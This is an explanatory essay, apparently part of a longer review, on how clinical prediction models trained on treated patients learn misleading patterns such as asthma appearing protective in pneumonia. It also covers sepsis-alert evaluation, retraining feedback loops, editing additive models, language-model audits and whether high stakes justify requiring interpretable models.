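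Strictly, the theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the past policy did not depend on the feature, and the hospital was already giving patients with asthma more intensive care. One way around this is to define the treatment as a hospital stay, whatever care it involved. Under that definition, all past patients received the treatment, using the model means withdrawing it from low-risk patients, and the table correctly lists a falling AUC as harmful. But if the treatment is intensive care, some past patients received it and others did not, and the table has no row for that.

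Checking calibration could reveal the danger much sooner. The model predicts two or three deaths among the first 50 asthma patients sent home, but about ten would occur. The gap is easy to spot in this invented example, though, because everyone the model sends home has asthma.

Suppose instead that a fuller model predicts a 5% risk for 5,000 patients, of whom only 100 have asthma, and that the other 4,900 do just as well at home as in hospital. The predicted number of deaths among the 5,000 is 250, and about 265 occur, a difference that chance could easily produce. Someone would have to look at the asthma patients separately to find the 15 extra deaths.

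### Retraining on patients the model has affected

When a model's accuracy declines, the usual remedy is to retrain it on recent records. In the asthma example, retraining makes the hospital alternate between admitting patients with asthma and sending them home, though each reversal exposes the error. When a prediction is self-fulfilling, retraining can make the error permanent, because the new records seem to confirm it.

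*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with ECMO, a scarce and risky treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In its hypothetical example, a hospital withholds ECMO from anyone with a predicted chance of survival below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't receive ECMO, and they die. The retrained model predicts 0% for such patients. Even if ECMO improved enough to save many of them, the hospital's records would never show it.

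Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, estimated how much using one model could damage later models. Using data from 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston, they simulated doctors acting on predictions of death or acute kidney injury. They varied how often the doctors followed the predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked. To compare models, they set each one to catch 90% of the patients who had the outcome, then measured its specificity.

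A model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after being retrained once. In a second scenario, the hospital used a model for kidney injury before building one for deaths, and the model for deaths lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When doctors used both kinds of model at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains the second result by noting that preventing one complication can also prevent the death that would have followed it. The records then include patients who survived despite alarming test results. A new model trained on those records can learn that such results are fairly safe, a confounded pattern that an earlier model helped create.

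These losses depend on assumptions about doctors' behaviour and the effects of treatment, which hospitals rarely know in advance. Retraining also helps in other circumstances. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) used six years of later records to test a model that predicts admission from the emergency department. Retraining the model every six months raised its average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893. The original model's performance fell mostly between 2020 and 2022, which suggests that the cause was the pandemic rather than the model's own influence.

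Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every setting, and they suggest that hospitals may have to record when a model has been used. Researchers could then separate out the patients whose care a prediction may have changed. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. That would slow the cycle in the ECMO example, but it would leave less data to learn from.

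### Sepsis alerts and the timing of treatment

A model's accuracy on past cases can also come from predictions that arrive too late to be useful. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, kills quickly, so hospitals use automated alerts to start treatment sooner. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the medical records company Epic Systems, is one of the most widely used alert systems in the United States.

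Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the model's first version on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. The model scored each patient every 20 minutes. The researchers used each patient's highest score up to a cutoff time, and varied only the cutoff. In the strictest test, they counted only scores from before a doctor first showed suspicion of sepsis by ordering antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

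| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% |

In about 85% of the sepsis cases, a sign of treatment came before the patient met the formal criteria. Much of the model's apparent accuracy therefore came from periods when doctors were already acting. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in a news release quoted by Becker's Hospital Review that the team suspected some of the model's data reflects doctors' suspicion of sepsis. A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's that other organisations, with different ways of working, had published evidence that the model improved patients' outcomes.

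Part of the drop may have other causes. Early in a stay, the model has less data about the patient. Stopping the count early also gives septic patients less time to reach a high score, which may help explain an AUC below 0.5. But alerts also came late in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (2024), where the median alert came 0 minutes before the onset of sepsis.

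The second version of the model does much better on this test. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of recognising sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

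Wong and colleagues collected their data after the new model had gone live, which they acknowledge could have inflated its accuracy. Their definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help create the case it is credited with predicting. They think the effect was probably small, because recorded sepsis rates did not change and the older model was already producing alerts at all four sites.

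Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* by hiding the scores from clinicians. In 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts, the second version had an AUC of 0.89 under the same type of definition. Counting only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotics did not lower the AUC, but counting only those from before the first lactate test lowered it to 0.75. A silent test like this measures accuracy more cleanly, but it can't measure what would happen to patients if doctors saw the alerts.

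Even a good AUC depends on whether the evaluation counts patients or individual predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found that the second version had an AUC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they judged every prediction separately. An alert can also come before the formal onset of sepsis and still be too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

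### What current guidance asks for

TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for reporting studies of prediction models, includes an item on describing the treatments patients received, where relevant. But Balcarcel and colleagues point out that it does not require researchers to report how predictions, and the treatments that follow, might affect a model's performance once it is in use. PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps reviewers judge the quality and risk of bias of prediction model studies. A favourable judgement means a study's accuracy figures are more trustworthy, but it does not show whether acting on the predictions helps patients.

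Wong and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI and described their methods and limitations in detail, but, as they say, their study was not designed to find out whether the alerts saved lives.

Regulators also emphasize accuracy. The US Food and Drug Administration's guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices call for monitoring after deployment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues read these principles as mostly about predictive performance, and say that a European Medicines Agency paper recommends monitoring only predictive performance. The radiotherapy model would pass such monitoring if the hospital tracked only its AUC, which measures discrimination. This is a realistic worry, because researchers assess calibration much less often than discrimination.

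Van Amsterdam and colleagues want hospitals to monitor changes in treatment and patients' outcomes. The simplest way to do this is to compare the periods before and after a hospital introduces a model, but other things may change between them. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) lists a San Diego study in which deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after the hospital introduced a prediction model. The study compared 705 days before with 145 days after, so an existing downward trend could account for some or all of the fall.

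### Randomising doctors or wards

A cluster-randomised trial removes that difficulty. Researchers randomly choose some doctors, wards or hospitals to use the model while the others do not, much as the pneumonia team proposed in 1997. Trends over time and other new policies affect both groups, so a difference in deaths larger than chance would produce is evidence of the model's effect, and the researchers need no theory about the past treatment policy to interpret it.

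Accuracy on past cases is a poor substitute for evidence about how using a model affects outcomes. *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems*, a 2020 review, covered 44 studies of models in use. Twelve did not evaluate clinical outcomes. Of the 32 that did, 22 reported an improvement and 10 found none.

Balcarcel and colleagues note that trials are expensive, that a result from one hospital may not apply to another, and that trials can take years, by which time the model or the patients may have changed. A trial can also detect that a model is harmful only after it has harmed some patients, which is a good reason to run silent tests first and to agree in advance on when to stop.

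In a trial at the invented hospital with 5,000 patients on each side, one would expect 550 deaths where doctors follow the model and 475 where they don't. Among patients with asthma, the relative difference would be much larger, with 100 deaths against 25. But if only 1% of the patients had asthma, the totals would be about 505 and 498, too close to distinguish from chance. There would be about ten deaths against two or three among the asthma patients, which the researchers might not notice unless they had planned to examine that group. They would need some reason to suspect what the model had learned about asthma to plan that analysis.

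## Finding and repairing a misleading pattern in a readable model

Reading a model before anyone uses it can give a reason to suspect that one of its patterns is misleading. The models Caruana and colleagues built in 2015 have a separate risk curve for each finding about a patient and add the curves together, so a doctor can check how asthma changes the predicted risk without having to understand the other 45 findings.

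### How an additive model reaches a prediction

A generalised additive model, or GAM, has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p).

E[y] is the predicted chance of death, x₁ to x_p are the patient's findings, and each f is a curve that turns one finding into a score. β₀ is a baseline that applies to everyone. The function g converts a probability into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of death. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

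Some findings matter more in combination. In the pneumonia data, cancer adds most to the risk of the youngest patients, which separate curves for age and cancer can't express. A GA2M therefore adds terms for pairs of findings, which a reader can view as heat maps:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j).

The program fits the single curves first, then ranks all pairs of findings by how much of the remaining error they explain. With 46 findings, there are 1,035 pairs. The pneumonia model includes 10 of them, for a total of 56 terms.

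Each curve is a sum of many small decision trees. Each tree splits the patients into a few groups based on one finding, and each new tree corrects a little of the error left by the earlier ones (boosting). Caruana and colleagues repeated this procedure on 100 random resamples of the patients and averaged the results (bagging). The variation between resamples gave them error bars for the curves. In current software, this kind of model is called an explainable boosting machine.

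The program then centres each term, so its average over the training patients is zero. If 10% of patients had asthma and their odds of death were 20% lower, the asthma term would be about −0.20 for them and +0.02 for everyone else. Centring lets an editor delete a term with little effect on the average prediction.

The model adds up the scores and converts the total s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The overall death rate of 10.86% corresponds to a baseline score of about −2.1. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If the other terms are all zero, an 86-year-old with that fever has a total of about −0.75 and a 32% risk of death. For a patient under 50, whose age term is −0.27, the risk is 20%. The fever adds the same score for both patients, but it raises the older patient's risk by about 17 percentage points and the younger one's by 12.

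The GA2M was readable with no measurable loss of accuracy. Its AUC on the original test patients was 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The neural network that the 1990s team held back had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so the GA2M and the neural network were roughly equal.

### What the 2015 model contained

The asthma term was negative, as in the 1990s. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain were also negative, which the original team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues proposed removing or editing these two terms if further investigation showed that earlier and more aggressive care explained them.

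Other terms reflected how the hospitals kept their records. Most patients had a recorded urea nitrogen level of zero, which meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. The model gave these patients a lower risk, presumably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. Heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A doctor who entered a normal rate of 80 would therefore get a score from a part of the curve that no patient data supported. Testing would not reveal this, because the test records had the same gap.

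The age curve jumped at 67 and again at 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance. The second might mean that doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it might be an artefact of the model.

Caruana and colleagues warn against reading any of these curves causally. The curves describe exactly how the model makes its predictions, but the predictions rest on correlation. Adding or removing a finding and retraining the model would change the curves for related findings. A striking detail in a curve could come from overfitting, another finding, something nobody recorded or a real effect.

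Reading every term is also practical only for small models. Their second model, which predicted readmission to hospital, had more than 4,000 terms. They suggest sorting the terms for each patient, starting with those that raise the risk most, and show the top six for three patients. A misleadingly protective term like asthma would be at the bottom of that list.

### Editing the asthma term

Our example is a patient with asthma whose other terms add up to zero, and we ignore the small shift from centring. The baseline risk of 10.86% equals odds of 0.122. An editor can keep the asthma term, delete it or reverse it.

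| Asthma term | Odds multiplied by | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| As learned | 0.80 | 8.9% |
| Deleted | 1.00 | 10.9% |
| Reversed | 1.25 | 13.2% |

A hospital that sent home everyone below 10% would discharge this patient under the first version and admit them under the other two.

The records don't show which version is right for that decision. They support 0.80, but only as a prediction for patients in hospital. Deleting the term amounts to assuming that asthma makes no difference once the other findings are known. The figure of 1.25 is just the reciprocal of 0.80. An expert who believed that asthma doubles the odds of death at home would enter 2 and get 19.6%. Whichever number the expert enters is a judgement, and combining it with the model's other terms makes it look more precise than it is.

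Entering the correct number for asthma would not be enough to make the model predict risk at home accurately. In the invented hospital, the odds of dying at home are 1.83 times as high with asthma as without. If an expert somehow knew this and entered it, the model would apply it to other patients' 10% death rate in hospital, not their 12% risk at home. It would then predict a 17% risk for asthma patients instead of 20%. The edit would put the two groups in the right order but leave both risks too low.

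The term can stay in the model if nobody's care depends on the prediction. Caruana's talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* gives the example of an insurer working out how much money to set aside.

### What repairs to a neural network leave behind

A neural network has no asthma term to edit. The repairs Caruana and colleagues list for it all change the training data instead, and each has its own side effects.

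Removing asthma from the inputs leaves related findings in place, such as wheezing, a common symptom of asthma that was one of the 46 findings. Suppose that 600 of the invented hospital's 1,000 asthma patients and 900 of its other 9,000 patients wheeze, and that wheezing itself has no effect on survival. Of the 1,500 patients who wheeze, 120 die (30 with asthma and 90 without), or 8%. Of the other 8,500, 830 die, or 9.8%. A network trained without the asthma input will learn to predict a lower risk for patients who wheeze. It will still underestimate the danger to asthma patients at home, and it will now also underestimate the risk for the 900 patients who wheeze but don't have asthma.

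If the network had both inputs, giving wheezing any weight would not improve its predictions, because asthma would account for the whole difference. That is a good argument for Caruana's advice, in the same talk, to keep such variables in the data and edit a readable model afterwards. The edit may still be incomplete. Explainable boosting machines cycle through the findings, so related findings can share an effect, and part of the asthma pattern could remain in the wheezing term. An editor would also have to check any pair term that includes asthma.

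Leaving the asthma patients out of the training data prevents the network from associating wheezing with their low death rate. But the network then has no examples of asthma to learn from. At best it will treat asthma patients like everyone else, which in the invented hospital means predicting a 10% risk for people who face a 20% risk at home.

Relabelling every asthma patient as a death would make the network overestimate their risk. Recorded deaths in the invented hospital would double from 950 to 1,900, and the network would predict almost certain death for anyone with asthma. The hospital would admit them all, which may be what the doctors want. But an asthma patient with a mild infection would rank above someone without asthma who was close to death, so the hospital couldn't use the ranking to decide whom to treat first.

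It is also hard to check what a repair has done. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), which applies additive models to satellite images of storm clouds, points out that retraining a black-box model may not produce the intended change.

That may be starting to change for small networks. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) trained networks to apply four rules for deciding which radiotherapy planning requests need a physicist's attention. Most had 433 parameters, compared with about 600 connection strengths in the pneumonia network. The researchers used the training data to plant flaws. For example, they made one rule apply only when another did, so the network never learned it separately. Claude Opus 5.5 received only the parameters and the written protocol. It identified the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks and repaired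 all 16, changing a median of three parameters. Conventional retraining fixed every network but changed nearly all the parameters.

The protocol was essential to this success because it specified the right answer for every possible request, and nobody has an equivalent document for asthma patients at home. The language model was also poor at recognising sound networks. It identified only two of five as sound without the researchers forcing it to answer.

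### Editing tools for clinicians

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that lets doctors edit an additive model without writing code. The user selects part of a curve and can flatten it, join its ends with a straight line, force it to rise steadily or delete it. The program immediately recalculates accuracy, shows what kinds of patients the edit affects, and keeps a log so others can review or reverse the change.

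The team used it on the pneumonia model with a physician. The predicted risk dropped sharply for patients over 100, so they set it equal to the risk for slightly younger patients. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004. They also smoothed out a jump of about 5 percentage points between ages 86 and 87. They deleted the asthma term and called this a conservative edit, since the term should arguably be positive. They say further experiments are needed to determine whether it should.

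A second model, trained on the records of 26,564 children, predicted which ones should receive treatment for sepsis. Its risk curve for temperature dipped between 103 and 104°F. The physician suspected that doctors were waiting to see whether medicine would bring the fever down, and flattened the dip so that these children wouldn't look healthier than they were. But the outcome in the training data was whether a child had been treated for sepsis. If doctors routinely missed some kinds of sepsis, the model would have learned to miss them too, and smoothing its curves wouldn't correct that.

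The accuracy display offers limited protection against a bad edit. Wang and colleagues note that overall measures barely change when someone edits a small part of one curve, so the program can also calculate accuracy for only the affected patients. A correct edit to the asthma term would still look like a mistake on both measures, as it would in any test on past patients.

Editors can also disagree. Seven data scientists tried the program on a model of loan repayment, which gave a lower score to applicants with almost no debt. Five thought this made sense because such applicants may have little experience with credit, but two of them raised the score anyway. One thought people shouldn't be punished for having no debt. The other wanted the curve to move in a single direction, but also worried that editors could add whatever relationship they liked. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their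 safeguards can't rule out harmful or malicious edits, and they call for guidelines.

Editing has spread beyond medicine. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) describes how to adjust a trained earthquake model's curves for features whose physical effects engineers understand. Within medicine, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) observe in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* that few studies of readable models have had clinicians inspect them.

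### Equally accurate models with different curves

An expert who questions a curve assumes that it reflects the data rather than the fitting method. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, tested this assumption by fitting additive models to the same data with several methods. On the pneumonia data, an explainable boosting machine had an AUC of 0.853 and a model built from smooth curves (splines) had an AUC of 0.852.

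They then replaced the recorded deaths with simulated ones generated from known curves, to test how well each method recovered those curves. On a scale where the worst method scores 0 and the best 100, the spline model's lowest score across the simulations was 3.6, while the boosting machine's was 40. Two models can therefore be almost equally accurate on real patients even when one model's curves are much less trustworthy than the other's.

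Some methods produce models that rely mostly on a few strong features. On records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, one such model showed little or no effect of race on reoffending, while a spline model of similar accuracy showed a strong one. Chang and colleagues warn that the effect of race can end up in correlated features, where readers won't recognise it. Similarly, if a model captured the asthma pattern through wheezing and chronic lung disease, its asthma term might be close to zero and a doctor would find nothing to correct.

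Removing a feature altogether can make a model less accurate for small groups without much change in its overall score. When Chang and colleagues removed race from a model that predicts income, its error rose by 0.15% overall but by 5.6% for the 311 people in the category for American Indians and Eskimos.

Splines also smooth over sudden changes. In intensive care data, the boosting machine's risk curve dips near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, but the spline curve does not. The researchers attribute the dips to treatment thresholds. However, the tree-based methods also produced a drop at 175 and a jump at 225 in a simulation where the true curve was smooth. The automated searches for jumps and humps start from curves like these, so some of what they find can be artefacts too.

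The asthma pattern is on firmer ground, because asthma has no curve to distort and the effect appeared in several kinds of model.

### Language models as inspectors

Checking dozens of curves is tedious, and a language model can do it quickly. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the curves of a pneumonia model one at a time and asked what was surprising. GPT-4 flagged the falling risk at high creatinine levels and suggested aggressive care as one possible reason. It also flagged the fall in risk as blood pressure rose as surprising, although very low blood pressure is a well-known danger sign. Its summary listed six surprising findings but omitted asthma. The older GPT-3.5 listed five surprises even when the researchers had given it no model to examine.

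Newer language models do much better. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. A flaw could be a reversed risk factor, an underestimated group of patients or an abrupt step in risk. GPT-6 Astra could only request predictions, but it found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three misses were on the same copy, which had the smallest reversed effect, 0.29 on the log-odds scale. The asthma effect in the pneumonia data is even smaller, about 0.22.

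The reports contained many other complaints. The explainable boosting machines drew an average of 22.5 complaints per audit. Of the reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test that Liu and Yang had set in advance, mostly because they described real but small steps. Doctors would need a way to sort through the complaints. A script written to detect the three kinds of flaw found all 24. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) likewise reports that language models performed about as well as well-designed scripts on simulated clinical networks.

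Liu and Yang also checked whether unexpected relationships that GPT-6 Astra found in the unaltered models held in later patients, and only 11% did. This check is useful for filtering out noise, but the asthma pattern would pass it as long as doctors kept treating asthma patients the same way.

### Confounded patterns that look right

Doctors and language models both look for patterns that contradict what they expect. The instructions in the stroke study define a problem as an effect in the wrong direction, a group whose risk doesn't fit its other findings, or a step with no clinical basis. A confounded pattern can meet none of these criteria, so this search can miss it.

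The main weakness of relying on expert review is that an expert may approve a misleading pattern because it looks plausible. When the invented hospital admitted only 60% of its asthma patients, for example, asthma raised the observed risk by 1 point instead of 8. A doctor would expect asthma to raise the risk and would approve the term. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) cautions that an expert may be unable to justify what a readable model has learned, but the greater danger here is a misleading pattern that the expert can justify too easily.

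The readmission model contains a possible example. Patients with 100 to 200 outpatient visits in a year had a lower risk of returning to hospital. Caruana and colleagues explain that many of them were dialysis patients who received regular care as outpatients. The explanation is sensible, and few reviewers would edit the term. But if a hospital cut back on those visits because these patients were at low risk, it could remove the care that kept them out of hospital.

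Editing can even make a confounded pattern harder to find. In the invented blood-reading example, observed risk climbs to almost 15%, drops to 9% at a reading of 15, where treatment starts, and climbs again to 14%. If patients were spread evenly over the readings and an editor used the GAM Changer tool that keeps a curve from falling, the new curve would rise to roughly 12%, stay flat between readings of 12 and 18, and end at 14%.

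The edited curve looks much more reasonable, but its predictions are worse for some patients. Patients with readings just below 15 received no treatment, so their recorded risk of almost 15% was their untreated risk, but the edited curve predicts 12%. At a reading of 20, the untreated risk is 20%, and the edited curve still predicts 14%. The edit also removes the sudden drop at 15, which was the only visible sign that treatment had changed the curve.

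## Whether high stakes justify requiring interpretability

When the pneumonia team held back its neural network, it gave up some accuracy for a model that doctors could check. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for the same choice wherever a prediction can seriously affect someone's life, in courts as well as hospitals. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) would allow black boxes for such decisions only when absolutely necessary, and says it is unclear whether they ever are.

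Applied to models trained on the records of treated patients, the argument goes as follows:

1. An accurate model trained on such records probably contains harmful patterns that nobody knows about.
2. Experts can find those patterns by reading a readable model.
3. Experts can't reliably find them from post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's output that a separate method produces after training.
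4. A readable model is nearly as accurate as a black box.
5. So where errors can kill, a hospital should prefer the readable model.

Behind this is a comparison between two causes of death, hidden patterns and lost accuracy. Let H be the number of deaths a hidden pattern would cause if nobody corrected it, and L the number of extra deaths from using a less accurate model. Let r be the chance that reviewers find and correct the pattern in a readable model, and b their chance of doing so with a black box and its explanations. The readable model saves lives on average when

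(r − b) · H > L.

In the invented hospital, acting on the asthma pattern caused 150 extra deaths a year. If reviewers would catch the pattern 60% of the time in a readable model and 20% of the time in a black box, the readable model would prevent an average of 60 more deaths a year than the black box. It is the better choice unless its lower accuracy causes more than 60 additional deaths a year.

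High stakes alone don't settle whether to require interpretability, because they raise both H and L. If the disease were twice as deadly, both sides of the inequality might double. So critics of the requirement can start from the same concern and reach the opposite conclusion. London points out in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that statistical methods often outperform clinicians and that clinicians overestimate their own judgement. London argues that medicine should use the more accurate method because lives depend on these predictions.

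How the model is used matters more than the stakes. H could be large if a hospital uses predictions to withdraw care, but it is close to zero if the hospital uses them only to add care, and then even a small loss of accuracy could be enough reason not to require interpretability.

### How common harmful patterns are

In the interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana says that every machine-learning model ever trained on medical data has learned half a dozen things that are "wrong", meaning true in the data but unsuitable for the model's intended use. In one of his examples, a model could rate a 105-year-old with pneumonia, asthma, heart disease and a blocked airway as low-risk because such patients get excellent care. In another, a hospital gives a daily baby aspirin to everyone with a certain heart condition, so no model can learn from its records what the risk would be without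 aspirin.

The figure of half a dozen is an experienced researcher's impression, not a count. The published examples come from a few datasets, mostly the 1980s pneumonia records and one Boston hospital's intensive care records. Researchers found nearly all of them in readable models because those were the models they could inspect.

It is still reasonable to expect the same patterns in black boxes. Any flexible method will tend to learn a pattern that improves predictions on the training data, and Lengerich and colleagues found the asthma effect in every kind of model they used. The premise's claim that the patterns are harmful is weaker. A pattern hurts patients only if care produced it and somebody then withdraws that care, and even for asthma the evidence that intensive care explains the low death rate is mixed. Some of Caruana's half-dozen patterns would probably never hurt anyone, but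 they have to be found before anyone can tell which ones.

### The price in accuracy

In 1997, Cooper and colleagues compared their eight methods by having each one pick out the patients it rated safest, from roughly the safest 10% of the test set to the safest 60%, and counting how many of those patients had died. At each size, the methods' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. When each method picked about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of those it picked had died.

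A difference of one percentage point could matter to patients, because the clinicians wanted a death rate of only about 1%. Among the roughly 870 patients in the neural network's safest fifth, two had died, compared with at least five for each of the other methods that could make so small a selection. That difference could easily be due to chance. Cooper and colleagues calculated that showing a real difference between logistic regression and another method would take between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients, depending on the comparison. The 1997 results therefore leave open whether the readable methods were worse by enough to matter to patients.

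Readable models had improved by 2015. Caruana and colleagues compared two kinds of additive model with logistic regression and two methods that combine many decision trees. Random forests average the trees' predictions, while LogitBoost adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. The second task was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
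|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |

On these two tasks, the GA2M was essentially as accurate as the tree methods. Logistic regression was the least accurate on both, so the accuracy lost by requiring a readable model depends heavily on which readable model is used. Part of the GA2M's advantage over logistic regression came from fitting its own curves. For logistic regression, medical experts had divided each reading into ranges by hand, such as ages 84 to 88. When Caruana and colleagues gave the GA2M those ranges instead of the exact readings, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

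Using a readable model seemed to require giving up much more accuracy on the 1990s team's other pneumonia dataset. The neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, so the network ranked nine more pairs of patients correctly out of every 100. Caruana and colleagues report no additive model for that dataset, so it remains unclear how much of the gap a newer readable model would close.

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tabular data with meaningful features. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed in performance by at most 1%. Because the researchers could interpret the results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. Interpretability can therefore lead to a more accurate model,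 but this benefit does not show up when methods are compared on one fixed dataset.

Rudin's other main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict rearrest. It requires more than 130 pieces of information, yet a model with three rules about age and past crimes is about as accurate. A shorter model also reduces the chance of data-entry mistakes. If people fill in 1% of entries incorrectly, around 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

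These comparisons are old by the standards of machine learning, and newer black-box methods for tabular data may again be more accurate than readable models. The comparisons also measure accuracy on past patients, for whom confounded patterns improve predictions. If a black box scores higher because it makes better use of traces of treatment, such as the hour of a blood test, its lead could disappear once doctors change how they treat patients. Some of the accuracy lost by choosing a readable model may therefore not matter for the decision.

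The argument is harder to make for images, because an additive model needs features that mean something on their own, such as age or blood pressure, and the brightness of one point in an X-ray means almost nothing by itself. Rudin accepts that deep neural networks perform much better on images and that interpretability is harder to define there, but thinks some forms of it can be built in without losing accuracy. Written notes raise the same difficulty, because someone has to turn them into meaningful features first, and a readable model can't use whatever that step leaves out.

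An interpretable model built from long medical records may be accurate but too long to read easily. The readmission data had 3,956 features for each patient, including summaries of doctors' notes. The GA2M was as accurate as LogitBoost on these data, but it had 4,456 terms. A doctor who spent one minute on each term would need more than nine working days to read the model.

### Whether people notice what a readable model shows

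The original pneumonia team noticed the asthma rule, and Caruana and colleagues later noticed the terms for chest pain and chronic lung disease. We can't tell from these successes how often reviewers miss a problem. Experiments with planted problems are better evidence, though most have used data scientists or members of the public.

In a 2020 study, *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori, Caruana and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted income from census data. Six worked with plots from an additive model, and the other five worked with a black box and SHAP, which divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs. The researchers had built in six common problems. For example, they changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, so predicted income spiked at 38.

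The participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average. Only four of the 11 became suspicious of the spike at 38, and one who saw it did not know the cause but decided it made sense. Only one noticed that three of the job categories were the same category under different names. Yet the participants rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. People who saw the additive model's plots read them more accurately and with less mental effort than those who saw SHAP plots. The researchers swapped the feature names for about half the participants, so that the least important features appeared most important. Those participants had less confidence in the model, and among them, users of the additive model were more sceptical than users of SHAP. But few participants in any group mentioned a suspicion, and about two-thirds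 of all participants rated the model as ready to use. More experienced people gave it lower ratings.

This supports readable models over SHAP, but gives little reason to expect reviewers to object to a strange pattern when they see one. The participants weren't census experts, though, and a doctor may react more strongly to "asthma lowers the risk of death" than a data scientist does to an odd spike in income.

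Readability can even make errors harder to correct. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, which came from a simple formula with either two features or eight. Only some people also saw the formula.

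People who saw the two-feature formula were better at working out what it would predict. But they did not follow good predictions any more closely than people who were given an eight-feature black box. This weakens another possible argument for readable models, that doctors will be more willing to act on their predictions.

The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it gave far too high a price for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with lower prices, produced the same result. In the fourth experiment, the difference essentially disappeared when the researchers added a note saying the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people who saw the formula had too much information to take in and overlooked the strange combination of rooms.

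How much work a model takes to read also matters. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out a readable model's prediction and how it would change if an input changed. People answered correctly less often when the model needed more calculation steps. Rudin cites evidence that people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. The pneumonia GA2M has 56 terms, although a reviewer can check most of them one at a time.

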